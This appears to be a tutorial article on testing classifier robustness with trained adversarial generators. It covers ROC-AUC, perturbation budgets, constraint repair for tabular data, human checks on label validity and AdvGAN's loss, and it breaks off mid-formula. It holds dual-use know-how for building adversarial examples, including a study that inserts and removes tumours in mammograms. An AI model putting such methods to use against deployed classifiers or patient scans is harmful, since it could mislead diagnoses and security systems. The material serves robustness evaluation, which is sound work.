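# Testing a classifier's robustness with a trained adversarial generator

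## What the test does and the ideas behind it

A classifier is a trained model that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam or legitimate email, tumour or healthy tissue, and photograph or AI-generated image. Its developers usually judge it on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. A robustness test measures how much the classifier's performance drops when someone slightly changes the inputs to make it fail. One such test trains a second neural network, an adversarial generator, to make these changes. The tester trains the generator against the classifier under test (the target classifier) without changing the classifier itself, then passes the whole test set through the generator and compares the classifier's predictions on the original and changed examples.

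### Scores, thresholds and ROC-AUC

Most classifiers compute a score before they assign a label. In a two-class problem, the score is often an estimated probability that the input belongs to the positive class, the class the user is looking for. A separate rule then labels the input positive if the score is above some threshold and negative if it is below. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, the default threshold on a probability is 0.5. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* gives tumour detection as a case where that default is a bad idea. Physicians worry much more about missing a cancer than about an unnecessary follow-up, so they may want to call a patient positive at a score well under 0.5.

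Moving the threshold changes a classifier's labels but not its scores. This matters for robustness because a small change to an input affects the score first. If a scan's score falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the label flips at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.1, even though the score changes by the same amount in both cases.

Testers therefore often want a summary that doesn't depend on the threshold, and the usual choice is ROC-AUC. The ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic, a name left over from wartime radar) plots the share of positives that the classifier catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. AUC is the area under that curve. The area has a much more usable meaning, which Google's *Classification* course page gives as its definition: it is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a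 randomly chosen negative one. Ties count as half. In symbols, with $s$ for the score,

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = P(s_{pos} > s_{neg}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{pos} = s_{neg}).$$

With six cases, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negative cases score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Matching each positive case with each negative case gives nine pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the positive case scores higher, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise.

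| | Negative, 0.7 | Negative, 0.4 | Negative, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The entries add up to 6.5, so the ROC-AUC is 6.5 / 9 = 0.72. The 6.5 is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, and *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* sets out the equivalence. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, so the ROC-AUC stays the same even though this classifier labels four of the six cases correctly at a threshold of 0.5 and only three at 0.65.

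A value of 1 means that every positive case scores above every negative one. Random guessing would give a value of 0.5. A value of 0 means that every positive case scores below every negative one, so reversing the scores would give a perfect classifier. Ordinary classifiers almost never get near 0, but classifiers under attack do.

### Why good held-out results do not show robustness

The examples in a test set normally come from the same source as the training data, and nobody chose them to make the classifier fail. A high score on them is good evidence that the classifier will do well on similar inputs, but very little evidence that it will do well on inputs an opponent has tampered with.

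Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images, two of which had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on clean images. The attack had full access to each detector and could shift each pixel by at most 16/255 of the brightness range. It lowered the ROC-AUC of both detectors to 0.00, which means they rated the fakes as less likely to be AI-generated than the real photographs. Changes of that size are visible, and Eddoubi and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but the slightly grainy images are still fakes.

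In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers of simulated particle collision data, using only changes that fit within the experimental uncertainty of each measurement. They also kept the distribution of each individual variable nearly the same, since physicists normally check those distributions. The attacks still flipped between 2 and 3% of predictions. This effect is much smaller than the collapse of the image detectors, but the field's standard validation would not have detected any of it.

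### Adversarial examples

Both teams were making adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong even though the correct answer has not changed. If the alteration turns a handwritten 3 into what any reader would call a 7, a classifier that answers "7" has made no mistake, so the input is not an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the standard illustration of two panda pictures that people can't tell apart, only one of which the network labels "panda".

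Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial examples in image classifiers by searching for the change to an image that most increased the network's error. A "hardly perceptible" change was enough to make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also make a different network, trained on different data, misclassify it, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

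*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that tiny changes to an image can greatly alter a classifier's output because their effects add up. For example, a simple classifier might multiply each of 784 pixels by a weight of size 0.1, positive or negative, then add up the results and convert the total into a probability. If every pixel is shifted by 0.05, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the total, each shift lowers it by only 0.005, but all 784 together lower it by 3.92. On the usual logistic scale, that reduces a probability of 0.95 to 0.27. In general, the change in the total is the size of the shift, times the average size of the weights, times the number of inputs, so it grows with the number of pixels even if the shift in each pixel stays the same.

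Random noise has no such effect, because its positive and negative shifts mostly cancel out. In the same example, shifts of 0.05 with random signs typically move the total by about 0.14, and 0.95 becomes roughly 0.94. Eddoubi and colleagues ran this comparison on real detectors. Random noise within the pixel limit reduced the detectors' ROC-AUC by 10 to 16% on average, depending on the limit. Adversarial changes within the same limit reduced it by 65 to 87%, even though the attack had been built on other detectors. Good performance under random noise is therefore not enough to show that a classifier is robust.

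Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried their method on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel's value by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Even with a shift that size, people can still read the digits easily, because each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink.

Since 2014, developers have learned to train classifiers on adversarial examples. This helps a good deal, but the classifiers still make more mistakes under attack than on clean images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), classifiers without such training fell to 0% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) under a strong attack, while classifiers with it kept between 57 and 74% across five medical datasets. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026)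 gets 93.6% of clean images right and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks. On ImageNet, a harder benchmark with a thousand classes, the four leading robust models chosen in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) fall from 71.0–79.7% on clean images to 42.2–62.3% under attack.

### From generative adversarial networks to adversarial generators

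Many adversarial generators borrow from the design of the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced as a way to produce realistic data. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into data, such as a picture of a face. The discriminator receives both real and generated faces and outputs the probability that each is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator's weights so that it tells real faces from generated ones more accurately and adjusting the generator's weights so that the discriminator mistakes its output for real more often. The paper compares the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who each improve because the other does. In theory, training ends when the generator's output has the same distribution as the real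 data, and the discriminator can then do no better than output ½ every time.

An adversarial generator receives a real input $x$ instead of noise, and typically outputs a small change $G(x)$, so that the altered input is $x + G(x)$. It trains against the target classifier, whose weights stay frozen, unlike those of a discriminator, which is trained alongside the generator. The training procedure uses the classifier only to work out which adjustments to the generator would make the classifier's answers worse. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the classifier's internals and gradients, at least during training. Some designs also keep a discriminator to make the altered inputs more realistic, while others just cap the size of the change.

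(The word "adversarial" is doing two jobs here, which confuses nearly everyone at first. In "generative adversarial network" it refers to the contest between generator and discriminator. In "adversarial example" it refers to the attack on a classifier.)

### The test in five steps

1. **Fix the allowed changes.** Before training anything, the tester sets a perturbation budget: the largest change to an input that the test allows, in a stated measure of distance. "No pixel moves by more than 8/255" is a typical one. Without a budget the generator could replace every cat with a dog and claim success.
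2. **Train the generator.** It learns on training data, against the frozen target classifier. The test set stays out of this step, so that the generator has to find changes that work on inputs it has never met.
3. **Perturb the held-out test set.** Each input goes through the generator once. The tester now has a clean test set and a perturbed test set, matched input by input.
4. **Compare predictions.** The classifier scores both sets. The tester counts the labels that changed and computes ROC-AUC on each set; the clean value minus the perturbed value is the AUC drop.
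5. **Check the generator's strength.** A small drop can come from a robust classifier or from a feeble generator, and the first four steps cannot separate the two. The tester has to attack the same classifier by other means and see whether they do more damage.

Published tests most easily go wrong at the fifth step, because a weak generator makes the classifier look more robust than it is, and the numbers still look normal.

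### One trained network, or a new search for every input

The "other means" are mostly per-input attacks, which came first and remain the standard. They start from scratch on each input. The kind that needs the least computation calculates the gradient, which shows for every pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, and takes one step in that direction. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time. An attack of $T$ steps runs the classifier forwards and backwards $T$ times for every input. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) aims to reduce this computation.

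Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, proposed replacing the search for each adversarial example with a trained network. They took the idea from artistic style transfer, where researchers had replaced a slow optimisation on each picture with a single pass through a network trained to imitate the result. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator and called the method AdvGAN. In their tests on 1,000 inputs, the generator took under 0.01 seconds, the one-step gradient attack took 0.06 seconds, and a slow optimisation attack took more than three hours.

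Those timings exclude the generator's training, which can reverse the comparison for a single test. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) trained generators against time-series classifiers, and one of their datasets has 180 series for training and 180 for testing. A ten-step attack on the test series takes 1,800 runs through the classifier. Their generators typically stopped improving after 10 to 100 rounds of training, which at 180 series per round takes 1,800 to 18,000 runs, at least as many as the attack. The generator saves computation when the tester reuses it many times, on large test sets or a steady stream of new data, because each further input needs only one pass through the generator and no gradient. It also simulates an attacker who studied the classifier once and no longer has access to its internals, which a per-input attack cannot do.

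The generator is fast, but it often finds fewer weaknesses than a ten-step attack. Baronov and colleagues compared the two by flip rate, the share of all inputs whose predicted class changes, on nine pairings of dataset and classifier. Their single-pass generator did better in three pairings and worse in six, even though they report only the best of several generator designs for each pairing. The widest gap was on a dataset of household power consumption, where the ten-step attack flipped 89% of one classifier's predictions and the generator flipped 46%, so a tester using only the generator would have found about half as many of these flips.

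## Deciding which changes to an input are allowed

A perturbation budget limits only the size of a change. A small change can still make a bank record impossible, and an altered scan can look realistic but show a tumour that was not in the original. If the prediction changes in either case, that is no evidence against the classifier, so testers also rule out inputs that could not exist and check that the correct answer has stayed the same.

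### Measuring the size of a change

A classifier receives an input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the columns of a table. If $\delta_i$ is the change in the $i$-th number, the two usual measures of size are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to as many dimensions as there are numbers. For two changes to a four-pixel image, with brightness running from 0 to 1, they come out as follows:

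| Change to the four pixels | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.03, −0.03, +0.03, +0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| +0.06, 0, 0, 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

An L2 budget of 0.06 allows both changes. An L-infinity budget of 0.03 allows the faint change to all four pixels but not the single brighter dot.

Both budgets are easy to enforce. For L-infinity, the tester clips the change to each input value so that it stays within the limit. For L2, the tester scales down the whole change by one factor, for example multiplying a change of length 0.09 by two thirds to meet a budget of 0.06. For images, the tester also clips the result to the valid brightness range.

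A budget means little unless the tester also states the distance measure, the brightness scale and the size of the input. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 12.2 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528.

Many image tests use customary budgets for how much each pixel may change. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and the robust ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues chose had been trained against changes of up to 4/255. Using a customary budget makes results comparable, but that budget may not suit the images at hand. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) instead examined attacked ballot images. Changes of up to 8/255 were imperceptible,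 changes of 16/255 began to show, and changes of 32/255 were easy to detect. By 16/255, all six classifiers had failed on every example of the more successful kind of attack. Because results can depend heavily on the budget, it is safer to test at several budgets and report all the results.

### Tying the budget to measurement error

For a photograph, the limit on changes is a guess at what people will overlook. For data from an instrument, the limit can often have a better basis, because the people who run the instrument know roughly how wrong its readings can be.

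Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, built an attack on this idea for IceCube, a neutrino detector made of light sensors buried in the ice at the South Pole. They measure a change by dividing the shift in each reading by that reading's uncertainty $\sigma_i$, squaring, and averaging over all $N$ readings:

$$\eta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{x_i^{\text{original}} - x_i^{\text{changed}}}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

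Suppose one pixel records 200 units of light and another records 4, both with an uncertainty of 10%, or 20 and 0.4 units. An L-infinity budget would treat a shift of 2 units the same in both pixels. But that shift is a tenth of the bright pixel's uncertainty and five times the faint pixel's, so it adds 0.01 to the sum for the bright pixel and 25 for the faint one.

The attack then searches for the changed input that minimises $\eta$ plus the squared distance between the classifier's score and the score the attacker wants. There is no hard cap on the change, but an implausible change raises $\eta$ by more than it reduces the squared distance. Multiplying every uncertainty by a factor $s$ makes the attack more or less permissive, and $s = 1$ corresponds to the uncertainties the experimenters assume.

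In 2024, IceCube reported seven events that looked like tau neutrinos, a rare and scientifically valuable type. It expected about half an event from background. A neural network had helped select the seven. At $s = 1$, the attack reversed the network's decision on one of them. Reversing the other six took an $s$ of about 10, which would mean readings that are wrong by about 100%, and the experiment rules out errors that large. In simulations, the attack reversed the decision at $s$ of about 1 or less for electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos, but it needed far larger values for real tau neutrinos. The one event whose classification changed at $s = 1$ therefore behaves like background, which fits the expected half an event reasonably well.

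The method is only as reliable as the input uncertainties it uses. The 10% uncertainty for every pixel is a simplifying assumption, and the formula treats errors as independent, although a calibration fault might shift many sensors together. The paper also gives a version for correlated errors, which uses their covariance matrix. For particle jets from the CMS experiment at CERN, the team had more than 600 input quantities and no good uncertainties for them, so they used a single arbitrary scale. ROC-AUC fell from 0.932 to 0.887 at $s = 0.0003$ and to 0.752 at $s = 1$. These figures show how performance declines as the changes grow, but not whether the classifier would still perform well under the detector's real errors.

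MiniFool runs a new search for each input, which can take a few seconds. A tester can use the same units with a trained generator by dividing each feature by its uncertainty before measuring the change. An L-infinity budget of 1 then means that no feature changes by more than its uncertainty.

### Realism in images

Papers on image attacks often report a similarity score as well as a budget. There are three common ones.

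Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the full brightness range with the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel, on a logarithmic scale in decibels. Higher values mean more similar images. If every pixel changes by 8/255, PSNR is 30 dB, and at 16/255 it is 24 dB. For images of a given size, PSNR depends only on the L2 distance, so a minimum PSNR is equivalent to an L2 budget.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows of the two images, and equals 1 for identical images. It falls more for scrambled texture than for an even brightening. LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs both images through a trained neural network and measures how far the network's internal responses differ, so identical images score 0. LPIPS tends to match human judgement better than pixel-by-pixel measures, but a change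 designed to fool one neural network may also distort the LPIPS score, since that score comes from a neural network too.

None of these scores measures whether the meaning of an image has changed. Suppose a generator paints a tumour over 1% of a scan by shifting those pixels by a fifth of the brightness range. The PSNR is 34 dB, better than for faint noise of 8/255 over the whole image, which does not change the diagnosis. An image can also score badly and keep its meaning. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of altering exercise images to stop students from cheating with AI, reports a PSNR of 26.08 dB and an SSIM of only 0.580, which looks like substantial damage. But three annotators compared all 300 pairs of clean and altered images without knowing which was which, and found that the content relevant to the task had survived in the large majority.

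### Rules between columns in a table

For tabular data, realism depends more on logic than on appearance. *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a credit-scoring table, where a customer's average transaction cannot exceed the maximum transaction. A record that breaks this rule cannot describe a real customer, however small the change that produced it. Distance budgets also don't account for the usual relationships between columns. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025), a standard gradient attack moves records visibly away from the original data distribution, so an anomaly detector could catch them.

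*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, sorts the necessary constraints into three kinds. First, an attacker could not change some columns, such as a date of birth on file. Second, any new value in the remaining columns must match the column's type and stay within its range. Third, some columns depend on one another. For example, an average cannot exceed the maximum. Only 13 of the 53 studies reviewed dealt with all three kinds.

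Ignoring the rules about which changes are allowed can ruin a test. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) found this in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* when they attacked a classifier that detects network intrusions. Their table stored each categorical feature, such as the state of a connection, as a group of columns in which exactly one holds a 1 and the rest hold 0. An attack designed for images changed 81.8% of the classifier's predictions on 1,000 records, partly by writing values as high as 247,739 into those columns. When the team forced the attack's output back into valid categories, the attack changed 42.9% of the predictions.

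Silva and colleagues also tried keeping the invalid records and giving them less weight the further they strayed from the originals. This reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%, which is misleading in the other direction. They combine their results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. Judged by the strongest attack for each goal, the classifier scored 73 when the attacks ignored the rules and the team discounted the results, but only 13 when the attacks respected the rules. One attack designed for tables changed 89.2% of predictions while staying within the limits. Discounting bad records removes false alarms, but it doesn't find the valid records that would have fooled the classifier. (Even the "valid" records here passed only checks on types and categories, since the tool does not yet test dependencies between columns.)

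### Moving an invalid record to a valid one

Generators rarely learn such rules by themselves. In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) trained five kinds of generator on six datasets to produce synthetic records rather than attacks. In more than half of the 30 combinations, most records broke at least one rule, and in one combination all of them did. In a hospital dataset, for instance, a generator often made a patient's minimum haemoglobin level higher than the maximum.

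Their remedy is a repair step after the generator. The user writes each rule as a linear inequality, such as "maximum − average ≥ 0", and chooses an order for the columns. The repair step goes through the columns in that order. For each column, it calculates the lowest and highest values that the rules allow, given the columns it has already settled. It changes a value only if it falls outside that range, moving it to the nearest end.

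Suppose the rules require the first number to be at least as large as the second, and the second to be greater than 5. The first must then be greater than 5 too. Given the record (7, 3), the repair step keeps the 7. The second number must now be above 5 and no higher than 7, so the repair step raises the 3 to 5.1, if 0.1 is the smallest increment the user allows. The record (3, 3) becomes (5.1, 5.1). Stoian and colleagues prove that the repaired record always satisfies the rules, provided that the rules don't contradict each other.

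The result of the repair step depends on the order of the columns. Suppose a customer has a maximum transaction of 400 and an average of 390, and the generator raises the average to 450. If the maximum comes first, the repair step lowers the average to 400, and the final change is only 10. If the average comes first, the repair step raises the maximum to 450, so the columns have changed by 60 and 50, and the L2 distance has grown from 60 to 78. Repair can therefore push a record over the budget, and a record that fooled the classifier may no longer do so, so the tester has to measure and score the repaired version. Columns that an attacker cannot change keep their original values if they are placed first.

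Dyrmishi and colleagues added this repair step to adversarial generators, either during training or only afterwards, and in most cases it raised the share of successful attacks.

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) repairs whole-number columns by rounding back towards the original value, so a count raised from 3 to 4.6 becomes 4 and the rounding cannot push it over the limit. If a column must equal a formula of other columns, such as their total, the method recalculates it. The original repair step cannot handle either/or rules, such as "the balance is zero or at least 1,000", because they leave a gap in the allowed values. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) presents a later version that handles them.

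If no expert can supply the rules, software can look for them in the data. *CaFA* (2025) searches for combinations of values that never occur together, and uses a logic solver to change records that contain them into permitted ones. A person needs to check these rules, because a combination missing from the data may be rare rather than impossible. A rule that forbids rare but real records makes the classifier look safer than it is.

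### Keeping the correct label

*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which the label depends on only one direction in the data. The attacker may move an input only at right angles to that direction, so the correct label cannot change, and any large change in the output is an error by the predictor. No such formula is known for labels like "cat" or "tumour", so testers usually assume that a small change leaves the label the same, and careful testers then ask people to check.

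Small changes to an image invalidate its original label more often than one might expect. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best CIFAR-10 classifier with changes inside the customary limit of 8/255, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the misclassified images. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule 727 images, or 28%, were invalid because they no longer showed anything clear or clearly showed the wrong object. Removing them raised the classifier's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%. The 28% is a rough figure, since only three people labelled the images, all of them from the team, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people sometimes misread even the clean ones. The 79.5% may also be too high,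 since an attack restricted to valid changes might have fooled the classifier on some of the removed images.

A small change to an image can also alter its correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made changes of this kind in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* and had 40 people look at the results. A classifier that keeps its old answer on one of these images is wrong, but an ordinary robustness test would count the unchanged answer as a success.

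The way testers question human judges also matters. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) had five judges vote on each image before and after it was altered. They could answer that the image showed the intended class, something else, or nothing meaningful, or that it was unclear. The judges rejected about 53 of every 192 images before any alteration, because the originals came from an image generator. Without the first vote, testers would have wrongly attributed those rejections to the attack. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) asked five annotators a looser question, whether two images show the "same item", and told them to ignore added or missing accessories. That question would be unsuitable for testing a classifier meant to detect those accessories.

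Reznik and colleagues had ten people judge each image and say how sure they were. They included five unmistakable images to catch inattentive participants, repeated 30 images to check consistency, and dropped four of the 64 participants. Individual answers still matched the majority of the other participants only 85 to 87% of the time, but these images were unusually hard because the team had designed them to make classifiers disagree.

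### Inserted and removed tumours

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) deliberately changed the image content that determines the label. They used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer. They trained a classifier to tell cancer from no cancer, then trained one generator to insert cancerous-looking tissue into negative images and another to remove cancerous tissue from positive ones. The generators' training penalised large differences from the original image but set no fixed budget. It did not use the frozen classifier as a target, although the discriminator started as a copy of it.

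The test set had 74 positive and 364 negative images, and the team ran the experiment at two resolutions.

| | 1728 × 1408 pixels | 1024 × 832 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Positive images classified correctly | 44 of 74 | 43 of 74 |
| Of these, reversed after removal of cancerous tissue | 42 | 38 |
| Negative images classified correctly | 319 of 364 | 303 of 364 |
| Of these, reversed after insertion of cancerous tissue | 209 | 202 |
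| All initially correct cases reversed | 251 of 363 (69.1%) | 240 of 346 (69.4%) |
| AUC on real images | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| AUC on fakes, labels flipped | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| AUC on fakes, original labels | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Zhou and colleagues flipped the labels of the fakes, so that an image with an inserted tumour counted as positive. They took the resulting AUC of 0.94 to mean that the fakes had largely fooled the classifier. With the original labels, the AUC is 1 − 0.94 = 0.06, because switching the labels reverses whether each pair of images is correctly ordered. They conclude from the AUCs at the two resolutions that the high-resolution fakes were more likely to fool the classifier. At their threshold of 0.5, though, the classifier's decision was reversed in almost exactly the same share of cases at both resolutions.

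They also asked five breast-imaging specialists to judge whether each of 436 high-resolution images, half of them fake, was real. The specialists then studied 100 real images next to their altered versions before judging 440 new images.

| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes spotted before the lesson | Real images recognised before | Fakes spotted after | Real images recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
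| 1 (14) | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

Before the lesson, the readers spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. Those rates overstate some readers' skill. Reader 2, for example, spotted half of the fakes but also called a third of the real images fake, which is not much better than guessing. The lesson helped Reader 3 with little loss, made Reader 2 more likely to call any image fake, and seems to have confused Reader 5.

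Whether a classifier is wrong to label an image with an inserted tumour positive depends on what the label is meant to describe. If it describes what the image shows, the classifier is right, because it has found the tumour that the generator added. The 0.94 is then a good result, and the altered images are not adversarial examples, because their correct label has changed. If the label describes whether the patient has cancer, the classifier is wrong, because altering the image did not change the patient's condition.

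Zhou and colleagues focus on the patient. A false diagnosis does harm however it came about. Hackers or malware could alter scans inside a hospital, and the motives might include money, insurance fraud or improving the results of a clinical trial. Zhou and colleagues also argue that this attack is harder to catch than faint noise. When noise fools a classifier, a radiologist can see that the diagnosis doesn't match the scan, but a convincing insertion makes the scan match the false diagnosis.

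These are good reasons to call it an attack on a hospital, but weaker reasons to call it a test of the classifier's robustness, because a classifier that ignored the inserted tumours would probably ignore some real ones too. A hospital would do better to protect its image files against tampering, or to detect altered scans before they reach the classifier. The flipped labels are also unconfirmed. They record what the generators were supposed to do, but the radiologists judged only whether the images were real, not whether they showed cancer.

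### A checklist before training the generator

The tester should make most of these decisions before training the generator, when they don't yet know which choices would make the classifier look more robust than it is. They should also plan the reviews in items 6 and 7 before training, but will need the generator's output to carry them out.

1. Write down what the label describes, such as what the scan shows or what is true of the patient. Allow only changes that leave that answer alone.
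2. State the distance measure, the scale of the numbers and the budget, with a reason for the budget. Plan to test at a smaller and a larger one too.
3. For instrument readings, divide each feature by its uncertainty and record where the uncertainty came from.
4. For tables, list the columns that an attacker cannot change, the type and range of the others, and the rules between columns. Run the real records through the rules first. If real records fail, either a rule is wrong or the data contain errors.
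5. Decide how to repair invalid records. Measure and score them after the repair, and report how many needed it.
6. For images, report a similarity score and look at the images that score worst, because an average can hide a few ruined ones.
7. Have people review a random sample of the changed inputs that fooled the classifier. In the CIFAR-10 study, the 727 invalid images were 28% of the classifier's errors but only 7% of the whole test set, so a sample of everything would have made the problem look small. *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for video models, had three people check 200 items for each type of change. If 200 items turn up no changed labels, the true rate is probably below 1.5%.
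8. Show reviewers the originals as well, hide which version is which, and fix the voting rule in advance. *EST-PRM* (2026), which altered chains of mathematical reasoning, also reports how well its three reviewers agreed (0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Low agreement means that the label was doubtful to begin with.
9. Decide what happens to inputs that fail the review. Dropping them and counting them as failed attacks give different results, so report the figures before and after.

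## Training the generator

After deciding which changes to allow, the tester trains a network, the generator, to find those that make the classifier err. Training repeatedly adjusts the generator's weights to lower a loss, a number that is small when the generator's output is what the tester wants. Many later designs reuse parts of the loss from AdvGAN, a method Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2018.

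### The three parts of AdvGAN's loss

Two networks evaluate the altered input $x + G(x)$, where $G(x)$ is the generator's change: the target classifier $f$ and the discriminator $D$. The loss has a term for each network and a third for the size of the change:

$$L = L_{adv} + \alpha L_{GAN} + \beta L_{hinge}.$$

$L_{adv}$ is small when the classifier gives the wrong answer. Xiao and colleagues concentrate on the case where the tester picks a particular wrong class $t$:

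$$L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \ell_f(x + G(x),\, t).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the training inputs and $\ell_f$ is a classification loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to $t$. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1.

$L_{GAN}$ comes from the generative adversarial network:

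$$L_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log(1 - D(x + G(x))).$$

The discriminator's training raises $L_{GAN}$, and the generator's training lowers it. Only the second part depends on the generator. That part is −0.1 when the discriminator gives an altered input a 10% chance of being real, and −2.3 when it gives a 90% chance. The real examples come from the altered input's original class, so an altered 3 should look like a real 3. (In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a least-squares version of this term because it trains more stably.)

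$L_{hinge}$ penalises changes whose L2 length exceeds a bound $c$ that the tester chooses:

$$L_{hinge} = \mathbb{E}_x \max(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c).$$

With $c = 2$, a change of length 1.5 adds nothing to the loss, and a change of length 2.5 adds 0.5 before weighting.

One round of training goes roughly as follows:

1. The generator computes a change for each input in a batch. Xiao and colleagues used batches of 128.
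2. The training program adjusts the discriminator so that it separates the altered inputs from real ones more accurately.
3. The classifier and the discriminator score the altered inputs, and the program calculates $L$.
4. The program works backwards through both networks to find how each of the generator's weights affects $L$, then adjusts the generator's weights and no others.

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much realism and size count against damage.

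| | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ (realism) | Altered inputs fool the classifier but look artificial. | The generator barely changes anything, since the most realistic version of a photograph is the photograph itself. |
| $\beta$ (size) | Many changes are longer than $c$. If the tester then cuts them down to the budget, some stop working. | Training mostly corrects changes that are too long and makes little progress on fooling the classifier. |

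A high $\alpha$ can shrink the changes to nothing, and the test would then show a tiny AUC drop even for a fragile classifier. A high $\beta$ doesn't have this effect, because the hinge term is zero for any change shorter than $c$. Testers need to try several values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and keep the pair that lowers AUC the most on separate validation data while keeping the changes within the budget.

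### Choosing the term that fools the classifier

Often the tester doesn't care which wrong answer the classifier gives. The tester can then write $L_{adv}$ in several ways, which concentrate training on different inputs.

In a two-class problem, let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The classifier computes $p$ from a raw score $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which the generator needs to lower. The table shows how steeply each loss changes with $z$. Inputs with a steeper slope have more influence on the training.

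| Training aim | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cross-entropy of the true class (minimise $\ln p$) | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.99 |
| Lower the cross-entropy of the wrong class (minimise $-\ln(1-p)$) | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Lower the margin $z$ until it reaches 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Raising the cross-entropy of the true class focuses most of the training on inputs that already fool the classifier and almost none on those it gets confidently right. Lowering the cross-entropy of the wrong class does the opposite. Baronov and colleagues train their time-series generators this way, by computing the frozen classifier's loss with the inverted label. *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2018) uses the same formula for thousand-class image classifiers, where $p$ is the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted.

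The margin version compares raw scores directly. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019), it takes the form

$$\max\left(F_y - \max_{j \neq y} F_j,\ -\kappa\right),$$

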